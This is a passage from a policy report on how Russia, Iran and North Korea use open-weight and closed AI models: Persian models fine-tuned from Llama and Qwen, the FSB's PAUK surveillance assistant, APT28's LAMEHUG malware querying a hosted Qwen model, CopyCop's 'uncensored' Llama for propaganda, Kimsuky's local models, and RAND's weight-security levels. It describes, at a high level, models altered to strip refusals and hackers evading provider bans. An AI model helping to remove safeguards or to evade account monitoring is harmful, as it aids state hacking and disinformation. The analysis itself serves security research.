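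The platform's servers are in Iran, the data stay there, and the service keeps working on the domestic network when the international internet is down. This narrower kind of independence matters a great deal to Iran. In the interview, Asadi said that internet interruptions had driven organizations that relied on foreign services to the platform, and that growing demand had brought it close to capacity. He counted 50 to 60 organizations and companies as direct users, and another one to two million people who used the models indirectly through Iranian messaging apps and other programs.

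The project reported these numbers itself, and they don't measure how often anyone used the platform. Still, they make it the clearest Iranian case of dependence on open weights. Its customers had been using foreign services and would have lost them during each interruption. Without Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, the platform would have had little of comparable quality to replace those services.

### Persian language models and their parents

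Most makers of Persian language models say which foreign model they started from. One of the best-known models, from the Iranian company Part AI, is called Dorna-Llama3-8B-Instruct. *TARAZ* (2026), a test of knowledge about Iranian culture, includes six models adapted for Persian, all built on foreign models. The table lists the five large enough to compare with recent chatbots, along with a newer model from *Persian-Phi* (2025).

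| Model | Parent | Parameters | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersianMind | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 10,000 new vocabulary entries, then training on 2 billion Persian tokens |
| PersianLLaMA | Llama 2 | 13 billion | Adapters |
| Maral | Mistral | 7 billion | Fine-tuning on machine-translated instructions |
| Dorna | Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | Fine-tuning on Persian instructions |
| AVA | Llama 3 | 8 billion | Fine-tuning of a small share of the weights |
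| Persian-Phi | Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | Training in stages |

Adapters are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. This saves memory, which suits a laboratory with few chips. The sixth model in *TARAZ*, ParsT5, is Google's older T5 adapted to Persian with 35 gigabytes of text.

PersianMind shows how small the Iranian share of a model's training computation can be. Training its 7 billion parameters (N) on 2 billion tokens (D) takes about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations by the 6 × N × D rule. Meta had already trained the parent model on about 2 trillion tokens, so the Persian stage added roughly a thousandth of the original computation. The proportion is similar for T-Bank's T-Pro 2.0 in Russia, which is more than four times as large.

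Little published work compares these models with their parents. *Persian-Phi* reports that Dorna does better than its parent on Persian tasks and competes with larger models, but this may be based on evaluations by Dorna's own developers. In *MELAC* (2025), a broad set of Persian tests, OpenAI's models did better than all the others, including those fine-tuned for Persian.

Adaptation helps most where the subject is local. *Matina* (2025), which presents a collection of 73 billion tokens of Persian text, compares two versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Both were fine-tuned on instructions in several fields, but one first had extra pretraining on Persian text about those fields. On cooking, human judges preferred that version's answers nearly twice as often as the other's. (The paper calls the parent Llama 3.2, which Meta never released in that size, so it was probably Llama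 3.1.) A related paper by Hosseinbeigi, SeifKashani and colleagues, also called *Matina*, describes a model adapted from Llama that combines several adapters and aims to reflect Iranian culture.

But fine-tuning does not reliably fix a model's weaknesses. *MELAC* found that even models adapted to Persian did poorly on distinctively Iranian tasks, and that larger models did better within each model family. In *PARSE* (2026), a test of reasoning in Persian, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 beat the 7-billion-parameter version on all six kinds of question when neither was given examples first. The larger model's scores differed by at most 0.05 between the test's English and Persian settings. An Iranian ministry with enough memory to run the 72-billion-parameter model might therefore get better results by using it unmodified than by adapting a small one.

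Iranian developers have plenty of such models to choose from. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Persian in Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compares eleven, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2 and the Chinese GLM4. The Persian models in the table are all built on American or French models, unlike Russia's large models, which are built on Chinese ones. Most of the Persian models date from 2023 and 2024, when Llama and Mistral were the usual choices, and the list of models on the national platform suggests that Iranians have since turned to Chinese models as well.

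A shortage of Persian text gives Iranian teams a reason to adapt existing models even when they can get chips. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 73 billion tokens in the *Matina* collection are enough to train a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Meta used about 200 times as much text to train the small version of Llama 3. A team starting from scratch could add English text and train on the Persian text more than once, but it would repeat much of the work Meta and Alibaba have already done.

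Iran has people who know how to adapt and test models. *FarsEval-PKBETS* (Shamsfard, Saaberi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Persian benchmark built at Shahid Beheshti University with researchers from other Iranian universities. Amirkabir University has opened a laboratory called Sanjeh to test and rank Persian models regularly. IRIB News, the state broadcaster's news service, says the laboratory's tests will cover mathematics, literary language, law, medicine and resistance to attacks. None of those tests would show whose weights a model contains.

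Iranian programmers have also become much more active in open-source AI. Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped* reports that Iranians took part in 2,728 open-source AI projects in 2023, or 1.1 percent of the total, compared with almost none in 2010. Meanwhile, Iran's share of papers at international AI conferences fell from 1.9 percent in the years up to 2014 to 0.5 percent since 2022, partly because of sanctions and smaller research budgets. Iran is therefore better placed to adapt other people's models than to invent its own.

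The evidence above covers only models that someone has published or tested in public. A military or intelligence laboratory could have trained a model from scratch and kept it secret. Civilian institutions have less reason for secrecy, since Iran's government would gain prestige from a large Persian model of its own.

### The strike on Sharif University

Before dawn on 6 April 2026, an airstrike hit Sharif University's computing center, which housed the infrastructure of Iran's national AI platform. In an open letter, the president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) blamed the United States and Israel and said the attack had destroyed servers and decades of research data. An economics professor there told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down (Arab Times, *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026).

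Satellite images obtained by Al Jazeera (2026) confirm serious damage to a campus building, still visible on 12 June. They can't show what happened to the equipment inside. Tajrishi put the university's total war losses at about $53 million. He said the center had spent two years training Persian models and had served hundreds of companies. That is several times the number of direct users Asadi gave in January.

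By 2 June the vice-presidency was promising to redevelop the platform within days. According to Tehran Times, it told the news agency IRNA that the platform's core and software had survived and that it would turn to private companies to recover processing capacity. On 20 June Afshin said that the platform was back in service, according to the Iranian news agency ILNA (2026). He did not say how much of its old capacity it had.

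The recovery is easier to believe for a platform that depends on open weights than for one with unique models. Copies of Qwen and Llama exist all over the world, so Iran could restore those models from a backup or download them again. Replacing the servers would be much harder, and Iran could not replace any Persian data or fine-tuned weights that existed only in the damaged building.

### Government assistants and a promised Persian model

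The platform's most important customer is the Iranian state. About ten universities have built AI assistants for ministries on it, and the University of Tehran used the platform's models to make one for the oil ministry, Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports. Mohammad Bagher Ghaznavi, who supervises the program, said that 15 assistants had been added to the platform, according to Mehr. He said some ministries restricted access to their data, so the engineers used what they could get.

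These assistants are still fairly simple. Abdolhassan Bahrami, an official at the vice-presidency, told IRIB News that the government had started about 28 projects and the first stage made laws, regulations and existing data searchable with AI. The next stage is supposed to analyze the ministries' own data. He conceded that the program was not yet in full use. Ministries must now pay 30 percent of the cost, which Afshin defended as a way to find out whether they really want the assistants.

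Afshin also admitted that Iran's practical use of AI lagged behind its science, which he ranked 12th to 14th in the world. Half a year earlier he had cited a rise from 33rd to 30th in the Nature Index, a ranking by scientific publications. The two figures may come from different rankings, but an official can make Iran's position look much better by choosing which one to cite.

A separate plan would give Iran its own large language model. Afshin announced an open-source Persian model in March 2025 and said it would reduce dependence on foreign AI models, acknowledging that such dependence existed. The project still seems to be at an early stage. Afshin has told IRIB News that initial versions should be ready by the end of the Iranian year in March, and that the Academy of Persian Language and Literature will choose the name. Mehr reports that at another ceremony he spoke of useful results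 in Persian-language AI within two to three years.

Two other state bodies have agreed to develop what they call a native large language model. Iran's Information Technology Organization will supply the computing power, while the ICT Research Institute will gather the data, design the architecture and develop the training methods, according to IRIB News. The plan to design an architecture suggests that they want to train the model from scratch, but the announcement doesn't rule out starting from existing weights.

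### North Korea's published research

North Korea's AI research began long before large language models. Silver Star, the state-run Korea Computer Center's program for playing the board game Go, won several computer tournaments in Japan in the 2000s. Kim's 2024 survey traces the country's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute to 2013. It describes North Korean studies that used machine learning to check whether people wore masks properly during the COVID-19 pandemic, to keep nuclear reactors safe and to simulate battles. North Korean companies also advertise products with AI features.

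A more recent report, published in November 2025 by the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), which is affiliated with South Korea's intelligence service, examined North Korean research on face recognition, tracking several people or objects at once, compact speech synthesis and accent identification. The institute warned that these techniques could also aid surveillance and cybercrime. That concern is reasonable, but the research papers don't show that anyone has used the techniques for either purpose.

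According to news accounts of the INSS report, the researchers used an Nvidia GeForce RTX 2700, but Nvidia has never sold a card with that name. It is most likely an error for the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018 with 8 gigabytes of memory, though it is unclear whether the North Korean researchers, the institute or the press made the mistake. Whichever card it was, a single mention in a paper shows what one laboratory used and is little evidence of the best hardware in the country.

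An old gaming card is enough to train an image-recognition network. ResNet-50, which Microsoft researchers published in 2015, has about 25 million parameters. The usual training run, 90 passes through 1.28 million pictures, takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A card that sustained 25 trillion operations a second would finish in a day and a half, though a real one might need several days. A North Korean laboratory can therefore take a design like ResNet-50 from a paper and train the weights on its own pictures. Downloaded weights would save it some time and data, but it would still have the capability without them.

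Published accounts of North Korean research rarely make clear whether the scientists trained a model from scratch or started from someone else's weights. The accounts are better evidence of which tasks interest North Korean institutions, though they are incomplete on that too. Researchers need the state's permission to publish abroad, so military projects are probably missing, and civilian authors have reason to present their work as domestic. Outsiders can rarely test the systems to check the reported accuracy.

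North Korean researchers follow language models developed abroad. In February 2025 the state broadcaster Voice of Korea showed scientists at Kim Il Sung University apparently studying ChatGPT. It is unclear from the footage whether they had a working account or only teaching material. ChatGPT is a closed service, so the footage isn't evidence of whether North Korea uses open-weight models.

No North Korean language model has been documented, but someone in the country may still be running a language model. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an RTX 2070 graphics card. An office that used such a model for translation or programming would have no reason to write a paper about it. North Korea can probably build face and speech recognition by itself, but it would almost certainly need weights or a service from abroad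 for a capable language model.

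## Which models their armed forces, security services and hackers use

Three documented cases link Russian security services, hackers or propagandists to open-weight models. In the best-documented North Korean case, hackers installed programs for running such models while still using ChatGPT. The known Iranian cases involve closed services, mainly Google's Gemini.

One of the Russian groups used a *hosted open model*, meaning an open-weight model that another company runs on its own servers. The host can see the requests and cut off the user, as with a closed service, but the user can then switch to another host or download the weights.

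| State | Actor | Model | Access | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | FSB security service | Llama 2 | Local (planned) | Searching news and secret files | Leaked project documents |
| Russia | APT28, hackers | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hosted open model | Stealing documents | Captured malware |
| Russia | CopyCop, propagandists | Probably an altered Llama 3 | Local | Writing fake news | Operator's statements, errors in articles |
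| North Korea | Kimsuky, hackers | Unnamed language models, ChatGPT | Local and closed | Research, programming, possibly document search | Server logs, seen by one company |
| North Korea | APT45, hackers | Probably Gemini | Closed | Studying software flaws | Google's observations |
| Iran | APT42, hackers | Gemini and others | Closed | Researching targets, phishing, building tools | Google's observations |

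### The FSB's abandoned assistant

The FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, planned to use Meta's Llama 2 in an assistant for officers who monitor the opposition. The project was called PAUK, an acronym for "Portal for Analytics and Usage of Contents". *AI at the (Federal Security) Service* (2026), an investigation by the independent Russian outlet IStories, describes the project based on files from Mikord, a contractor in Kazan. Anonymous hackers broke into Mikord's systems in December 2025 and gave the files to a group that helps Russians avoid conscription, which shared them with IStories.

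PAUK was meant for the FSB's Second Service, the unit mainly responsible for suppressing the opposition. The FSB's information protection center ordered the system from Kvant, a research institute under the FSB, and Kvant hired Mikord to build it. Mikord worked on the project for about a year and a half, although the FSB and Kvant signed their contract only in May 2025. The system was due in October 2026.

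Officers in the Second Service compile a daily news digest for the FSB's leaders. PAUK would have gathered the news automatically from websites and Telegram channels, and stored approved items on a network with no internet connection, alongside scans, reports and other FSB records. Officers could then have used a chatbot running on Llama 2 to ask questions. Answers about a person of interest could have included a date of birth, a phone number and a license plate. An FSB supervisor expected 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later.

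The FSB could not have used a closed foreign service for this job, because it would have had to send its secret files to another country. But Sberbank and Yandex both had their own models by then, and the FSB could presumably have obtained a copy of one for its closed network instead of using Llama 2. PAUK therefore shows that the FSB was willing to build on an open-weight model, even one from Meta, which Russia has designated an extremist organization, but it doesn't show that the FSB had no alternative.

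Llama 2 was also a strange choice for Russian documents. Meta released it in July 2023 and reported that only 0.13 percent of its training text was in Russian. By May 2025 Mikord could have downloaded T-Bank's adaptation of Qwen2.5, which was newer and made for Russian. Perhaps nobody had updated the plans since early 2024. A lack of chips doesn't explain the choice well, because two 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold even the largest version of Llama 2.

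Around autumn 2025, when the first phase was due, a manager wrote in Mikord's task tracker that the project was suspended. A person familiar with the work told IStories that Mikord couldn't deliver the system on time. An IT specialist who reviewed the files for the journalists thought the team probably lacked experience with language models. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) gives the same account, but it relies on IStories' documents and so isn't independent confirmation.

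The leaked files are strong evidence of what the FSB ordered, but not of what it uses now. The digests suggest the Second Service already searches and filters news with a product from the Russian company Kribrum. The FSB may also have given the chatbot project to another contractor since the leak.

### A hosted Qwen model in Russian malware

On 17 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, published *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), which describes malware that got instructions from a language model while it was running. According to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a summary by SSSCIP, the Ukrainian government agency that oversees CERT-UA, the hackers emailed LAMEHUG to government bodies in messages that seemed to come from a ministry. The malware collected documents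 and information about the infected computer, and used the model to turn written descriptions of these tasks into commands.

The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a version of Alibaba's Qwen made for programming, according to The Hacker News (2025) and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking groups and their software. The malware accessed the model through the American company Hugging Face. The evidence is good because investigators had the malware and could see which service it contacted.

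The identity of the hackers is less certain. CERT-UA attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a group controlled by Russia's security services. *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that CERT-UA gave no reasons. Google's threat researchers also attributed the malware to APT28 in November 2025.

APT28 used an open-weight model here but gave up the privacy of running it themselves. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far too much to hide on a victim's office computer, so the malware had to send its requests to a server. The hackers could have set up their own server but chose one that an American company could monitor and shut off.

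The case is weak evidence of dependence. The model only had to write short, ordinary commands, which many open and closed models can do, and APT28 had been stealing documents for well over a decade without any language model.

### A propaganda network with its own servers

CopyCop, a Russian influence network, very probably runs altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. It uses language models to rewrite articles from real news organizations with a pro-Russian slant. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 websites the network set up between January and September 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets in Western countries. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and from the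 GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

Much of the evidence comes from Dougan himself. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, he said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models, and mentioned an "uncensored" Llama, one altered to refuse fewer requests. An interview he gave to French television showed a script that calls Ollama, a program for running models locally. Recorded Future also found a login page for similar software on a website linked to him.

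The evidence that CopyCop uses an altered Llama model is much stronger than the evidence for which version it uses. One published article contained a message from the model giving its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future compared this with the official cutoff of March 2023 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and picked the two most popular uncensored versions as likely candidates. But the company acknowledges that models often get their cutoff wrong, and popularity is a weak reason to choose between versions.

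Dougan dislikes Western models as they are. He complained at the roundtable that no very good model existed for amplifying Russian news, and called for models trained from a Russian perspective. The US Treasury said when it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in December 2024 that the center had built its own server to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block its work. The GRU reportedly helped pay for it.

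Removing a local model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this helps explain why CopyCop keeps publishing articles with the model's messages still in them. The network gained cheap text in many languages, recently including Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, but Recorded Future saw only marginal improvements in CopyCop's methods overall. The GRU could perhaps have asked a Russian developer for a model instead. If so, CopyCop uses open weights for convenience and would lose little without them.

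### Kimsuky's experiments with local models

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians published evidence that Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, had prepared to run language models on its own machines. Genians had spent months analyzing logs from servers that the group used to control infected computers. The logs also recorded the hackers using these servers to test malware, manage stolen data and study AI.

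Genians found traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running models locally. Some press reports mistook these programs for models. The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools*, for example, calls them "open models". A program's name doesn't show whose weights it ran. Ollama can run Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and many others, while Msty can also connect to closed services such as ChatGPT. GPT4All's list of the models it manages was on the server, but Genians hasn't named any of the models on it.

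The hackers did more than download the programs. Ollama creates a pair of key files the first time someone starts it, and these files were in the logs. GPT4All's folder contained a database for a feature that searches the user's own documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer from documents that weren't in its training data.

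Genians takes the database as direct evidence that the hackers tried to connect documents they had to a model. Genians hasn't identified the documents, so it is an inference that the hackers used the feature on stolen files. Searching stolen files would be an obvious use, since a group that steals thousands of documents needs a way to find the valuable ones.

The one open-weight model that appears in the logs is Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The hackers had stored copies of it, along with a Korean guide to extracting text from recordings. They could use Whisper to transcribe stolen recordings of calls and meetings without sending them to OpenAI.

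The hackers had also collected software for building AI into their own programs, including tools that run local models on GPUs and tools that connect to OpenAI's paid services. They had saved many Korean web tutorials, including introductory guides to machine learning. Genians found no large training datasets, fine-tuned models or other signs of training. It concluded that the group was learning to build existing AI into its attacks and had not started to make its own. That conclusion covers only these servers, and another North Korean unit could be more advanced.

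The same operators also used closed services. The logs show someone writing a technical question in Korean, translating it into English with Google Translate and pasting the translation into ChatGPT. The operators also had several installers for Cursor, an American AI programming tool, and used it to edit files. This doesn't match The Next Web's description of the group as avoiding commercial chatbots. The hackers apparently used local models to supplement closed services.

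A second report, Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*, examines malicious files from 11 to 19 August 2026. Some of Kimsuky's bait documents had the name of opencode, an AI programming agent, in their metadata. Others contained the placeholder "temporary value" where a figure belonged, a sign that nobody had checked the AI's draft. Opencode works with both closed services and local models, so its name doesn't show which kind wrote the documents.

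All of this comes from one company, Genians, which sells protection against such attacks, and nobody has independently verified it. Genians attributes the activity to Kimsuky because of several clues, including North Korean spellings in the typed questions and similarities to the group's earlier campaigns. The traces are specific enough to make the account credible. If the account is right, Kimsuky would lose private transcription and document search without open-weight models, but could still use ChatGPT and Cursor for help with translation and programming.

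### Hackers' use of closed services

Google has published the most detailed recent accounts of state-backed hackers using closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software vulnerabilities and test code that exploits them. Google thinks this would be impractical on the same scale without AI. Google doesn't name the model, but it could see the prompts, so the group was probably using Gemini.

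Iranian hackers have used Gemini for years. In January 2025 Google said that more than ten Iranian groups had tried it, and that Iranians used it more than any other state-backed hackers. In a February 2026 report, covered in ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google described language models as "essential tools" for state-backed hackers researching their targets. The groups using Gemini included APT42, an Iranian group that Google links to the Revolutionary Guards, and UNC2970 from North Korea.

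APT42 was still using Gemini and other models in September 2026, according to a report by the Israeli news site Ynet (2026) on Google's next findings. It had gone beyond writing phishing messages to developing tools for its attacks. Iranian propagandists were using language models to write detailed instructions for image generators, which produced realistic faces for fake social media profiles. Google said it had blocked the accounts involved.

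There is less evidence about Russian use of closed services. In May 2026 Google described two malware families used against Ukraine that contained a lot of pointless code, apparently written by AI to disguise what the programs do. The code doesn't show which model wrote it. Google also suspects that Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, used AI to imitate the voices of real journalists. In its January 2025 report, Google found little use of Gemini by Russian state hackers and suggested they might be using Russian models, local models or other Western services.

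Two other American companies, OpenAI and Microsoft, announced in February 2024 that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups: Russia's APT28, a North Korean group that overlapped with Kimsuky, one Iranian group and two Chinese groups. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, but that figure includes ordinary criminals and users from many other countries.

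Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans working for foreign companies under false names relied on its closed model, Claude, to write code and communicate with colleagues, and apparently couldn't do their jobs without it. North Koreans weren't allowed to use Claude, but this case is stronger evidence of dependence than any of the open-weight ones.

38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes a worker who copied the subtitles of a job interview into a language model and read out its answers, but it doesn't name the model. It also says that North Korean hackers have used WormGPT. Sellers have used that name for several criminal chatbots, built on both open and closed models, so it is weak evidence of which model the hackers used. According to iAfrica's coverage of Google's February 2026 report, some underground services that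 advertised independent models actually ran on commercial ones.

### Vision models in drones

Military drones are a different case, because their vision models can be small enough for a state to train itself. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that Russia's V2U attack drone carries Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for AI, and can find targets on its own. The agency did not say in that announcement whose weights the drone used. Iranian commanders have long claimed that some of their drones and missiles use AI, but have published nothing that would identify a model. 38 North reports that North Korea is experimenting with attack drones and other autonomous systems, some at an early stage.

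Developers have published many models that find objects in pictures, and a drone maker could adapt one to recognize vehicles. YOLO is a widely used family of these models. The smallest version of YOLOv8, from 2023, has about 3 million parameters and needs roughly 8.7 billion operations to process an image. Training takes about three times as many operations per image, so 500 passes through the standard collection of 118,000 pictures take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about half as many as training ResNet-50 takes, so an old gaming graphics card would be enough.

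Russia, Iran and probably North Korea could therefore train a basic target-recognition model without using anyone else's weights, if they had enough labeled pictures. The onboard computer, which is American in the V2U, would be harder to replace. A drone that followed spoken orders or reasoned about what it saw would need a much larger model, so its makers would be more likely to depend on open weights.

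### Why closed services dominate the record

Reports of hackers using closed services far outnumber reports of them using local models, but this is weak evidence of which kind they use more. Google and OpenAI can search their own records for suspicious accounts and publish what they find, while nobody keeps comparable records for downloaded weights. Google (2025) described attempts by North Korean, Iranian and Chinese state actors to misuse AI in November 2025, and Google Threat Intelligence Group published its fourth report of 2026 on the subject a year later.

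Each open-weight case became public because someone made a mistake or lost control of their files. Hackers broke into Mikord, Dougan showed his script on television, and Kimsuky did its AI research on servers that Genians could examine. LAMEHUG had to contact Hugging Face from its victims' computers. A more careful group running a model on an offline machine would probably never have appeared in a public report.

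The totals can mislead if investigators detect one kind of use more often than the other. For example, if 20 teams use closed services and 20 run local models, and investigators discover half of the first group and one in twenty of the second, they will publish ten cases of closed models and one of a local model, even though the two are equally common. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

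The record also omits hackers who disguise their accounts well, because a provider counts only the users it catches. Chinese and Russian companies publish no comparable series of reports, so an Iranian group that used DeepSeek's own service might go unnoticed in the West. The same group can also appear repeatedly, as APT42 does, so counting reports overstates the number of users.

Hackers can also run open models on their victims' computers. Ynet reports that a Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, broke into organizations' cloud systems and installed open models there, which gave it free computing power and avoided the monitoring on commercial services. The victim might notice the extra activity, but the model's developer would not. No public report describes Russian, Iranian or North Korean hackers doing the same, though the method would appeal to states short of chips.

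The lack of known cases of Iranian hackers using local models is therefore weak evidence that they don't use them. Walter predicted in March 2026 that Iran would turn to such models, but this remains unconfirmed. The evidence that Iranian hackers have kept using Gemini is solid, because Google observed it directly.

### Where closed services are a sufficient substitute

Hackers can do much of their work well enough with closed services instead of open-weight models. APT42 researched targets and built tools with Gemini, APT45 studied software flaws at scale, and Kimsuky's operators asked ChatGPT technical questions. None of these tasks required a local model. Hackers who use closed services also get a stronger model than most people can run at home, and they need no GPUs. Limiting open releases would probably do little to stop this kind of work.

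Lack of legal access has not stopped hackers in the three countries from using these models, since they can use a VPN or someone else's identity. Google reported in May 2026 that hackers were also getting around limits with services that share many accounts among users. The examples it described in detail were Chinese, so they show that this is possible, but not that Russian, Iranian or North Korean hackers do it.

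Closed services are much less useful for secret material, because the provider could read it, notify the victim or pass it to the police. PAUK was supposed to search the FSB's own files, and Kimsuky may have wanted to search stolen ones. Russia could use a domestic model instead of an open-weight one, but North Korea has no known language model of its own, and Iran's are built on foreign weights. North Korean and Iranian intelligence services therefore need open weights more than the FSB does if they want AI to search secret files.

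Hidden accounts are also unsuitable for large institutions. A few dozen hackers can replace a blocked account in a day, but a ministry with thousands of employees can't plan its work around a service it could lose at any time. Iranian organizations would also lose access whenever the country's international internet connection goes down.

Propagandists vary in how much they depend on open-weight models. Iranian influence operators used closed models to plan fake profiles, while CopyCop wanted text that Western models tended not to produce. Google says none of the attempts it saw gave propagandists a breakthrough capability. Losing either open or closed models would probably make their work less convenient and reduce their output before it reduced their influence.

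### Whether bans push hackers toward open weights

The best evidence that restrictions push users toward open weights comes from CopyCop. Its operator objected to the political views of Western models, and according to the Treasury, the think tank built a server because foreign companies would have blocked it. Both were reasons to prefer local models even if a closed service would have written better articles.

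OpenAI's bans may not be why APT28 and Kimsuky also turned to open models. OpenAI closed accounts linked to both in early 2024, LAMEHUG used an open-weight model in 2025, and Kimsuky had installed local programs by 2026. But open models improved greatly during those two years, so the hackers might have tried them without the bans. Kimsuky's operators were also using ChatGPT again, and APT28 chose a hosted model that offered little protection from monitoring. Genians points out that local models keep conversations away from outside companies, but the hackers never give this as their reason in the logs.

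Bans and monitoring probably lead groups to move particular tasks to local models more than to switch entirely. An operator can ask ChatGPT about a programming error and use a local model for stolen documents. To test this properly, investigators would need to track one group's activity on both closed services and its own computers before and after it lost its accounts, which no public study has done.

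Companies can do little about tasks that hackers move to local models. Google Threat Intelligence Group concedes that it has no direct way to prevent hackers from developing their own AI tools. Closing an account makes the hacker's work harder, but the provider also stops seeing the requests. If the hacker continues with a local model, the next evidence may have to come from another leak.

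## Whether theft or copying could replace open releases

Theft or copying might occasionally give Russia, and perhaps North Korea, a strong model, but neither would replace a steady supply of published weights well. Zuckerberg assumes that adversaries will get closed models anyway through espionage, but the known thefts by these three states have mostly brought in money, secrets, software and research. The large accusations of copying made in 2026 all concern companies in China.

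How much a state gains from theft or copying depends on what it steals or copies. Stolen weights contain the finished result of pretraining, so they save the state as much computation as downloading an open model would. Stolen training methods and code make a training run cheaper, but the state still has to carry it out. Distillation transfers some of a better model's skills to a model the state already has.

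### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

The usual framework for judging how well a developer protects its weights comes from the American research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies. It sorts attacks into five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5), based on the attacker's resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

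| Level | What it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Capable hacker groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Agencies able to run more than 100 such operations a year |
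| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most |

To build the scale, RAND listed 38 kinds of attack and asked the experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed at each one. It then placed each protection at the lowest level where attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it prevents. Probably only the top two classes of attacker could carry out eight of the 38 kinds.

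The experts scored theft from an average technology company with basic protection, so their scores are not the odds of stealing from a real AI laboratory. Each score also covers only one attempt. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND classifies operations rather than countries. A state capable of OC5 operations will mount them against only a few targets, so the danger to an AI company depends partly on how much the state wants that company's model. The experts disagreed most about defending against such operations. Some thought SL3 protections would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

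### The level the leading laboratories have reached

The leading laboratories are probably around SL2 or SL3, but this is an inference, because their levels are not public. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, also says the levels are not public, and adds that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 requires developers to store weights only on servers, so a developer that keeps them on laptops would fall short of even SL2 in one respect.

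The companies' safety frameworks describe goals more clearly than results. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. The policy did not aim to stop state programs that target the company specifically, so it was roughly equivalent to SL3. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 refers directly to RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for more dangerous models, but these recommendations don't show what protection is in place.

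More recent work suggests that SL5 is still some way off. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there. Nevo led RAND's 2024 study, and people who work on AI security have a reason to emphasize how much remains to be done. Still, a national effort would be unnecessary if companies had already reached SL5.

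If the estimate of SL2 or SL3 is right, a determined operation by a capable intelligence service could succeed. A company at SL2 would also be exposed to theft by its own staff, since RAND's definition of that level does not cover insiders.

### Known losses of weights

RAND identifies one clear leak, and arguably a second, of the weights of a model that was among the best of its time, and blames neither on a state. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta had started giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's older models. After each leak, anyone could download the weights, so Russia, Iran and North Korea gained as much as they would have from an open release.

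RAND's account includes no confirmed public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, and the US government's 2026 accusations concern distillation. This is weak evidence that no state has stolen any, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A government that stole a model would also have good reason to keep it secret. Sberbank, at least, doesn't seem to have benefited from such a theft, since Gref admits that Russia trails even China.

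### The three states' records

Of the three countries, Russia has the strongest record of breaking into technology companies. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had read its executives' emails. Two months later Microsoft said the group had also accessed some of the company's source code. Microsoft did not report any theft of model weights, but the breach shows that Russian intelligence can get inside a company with far more security staff than most AI developers.

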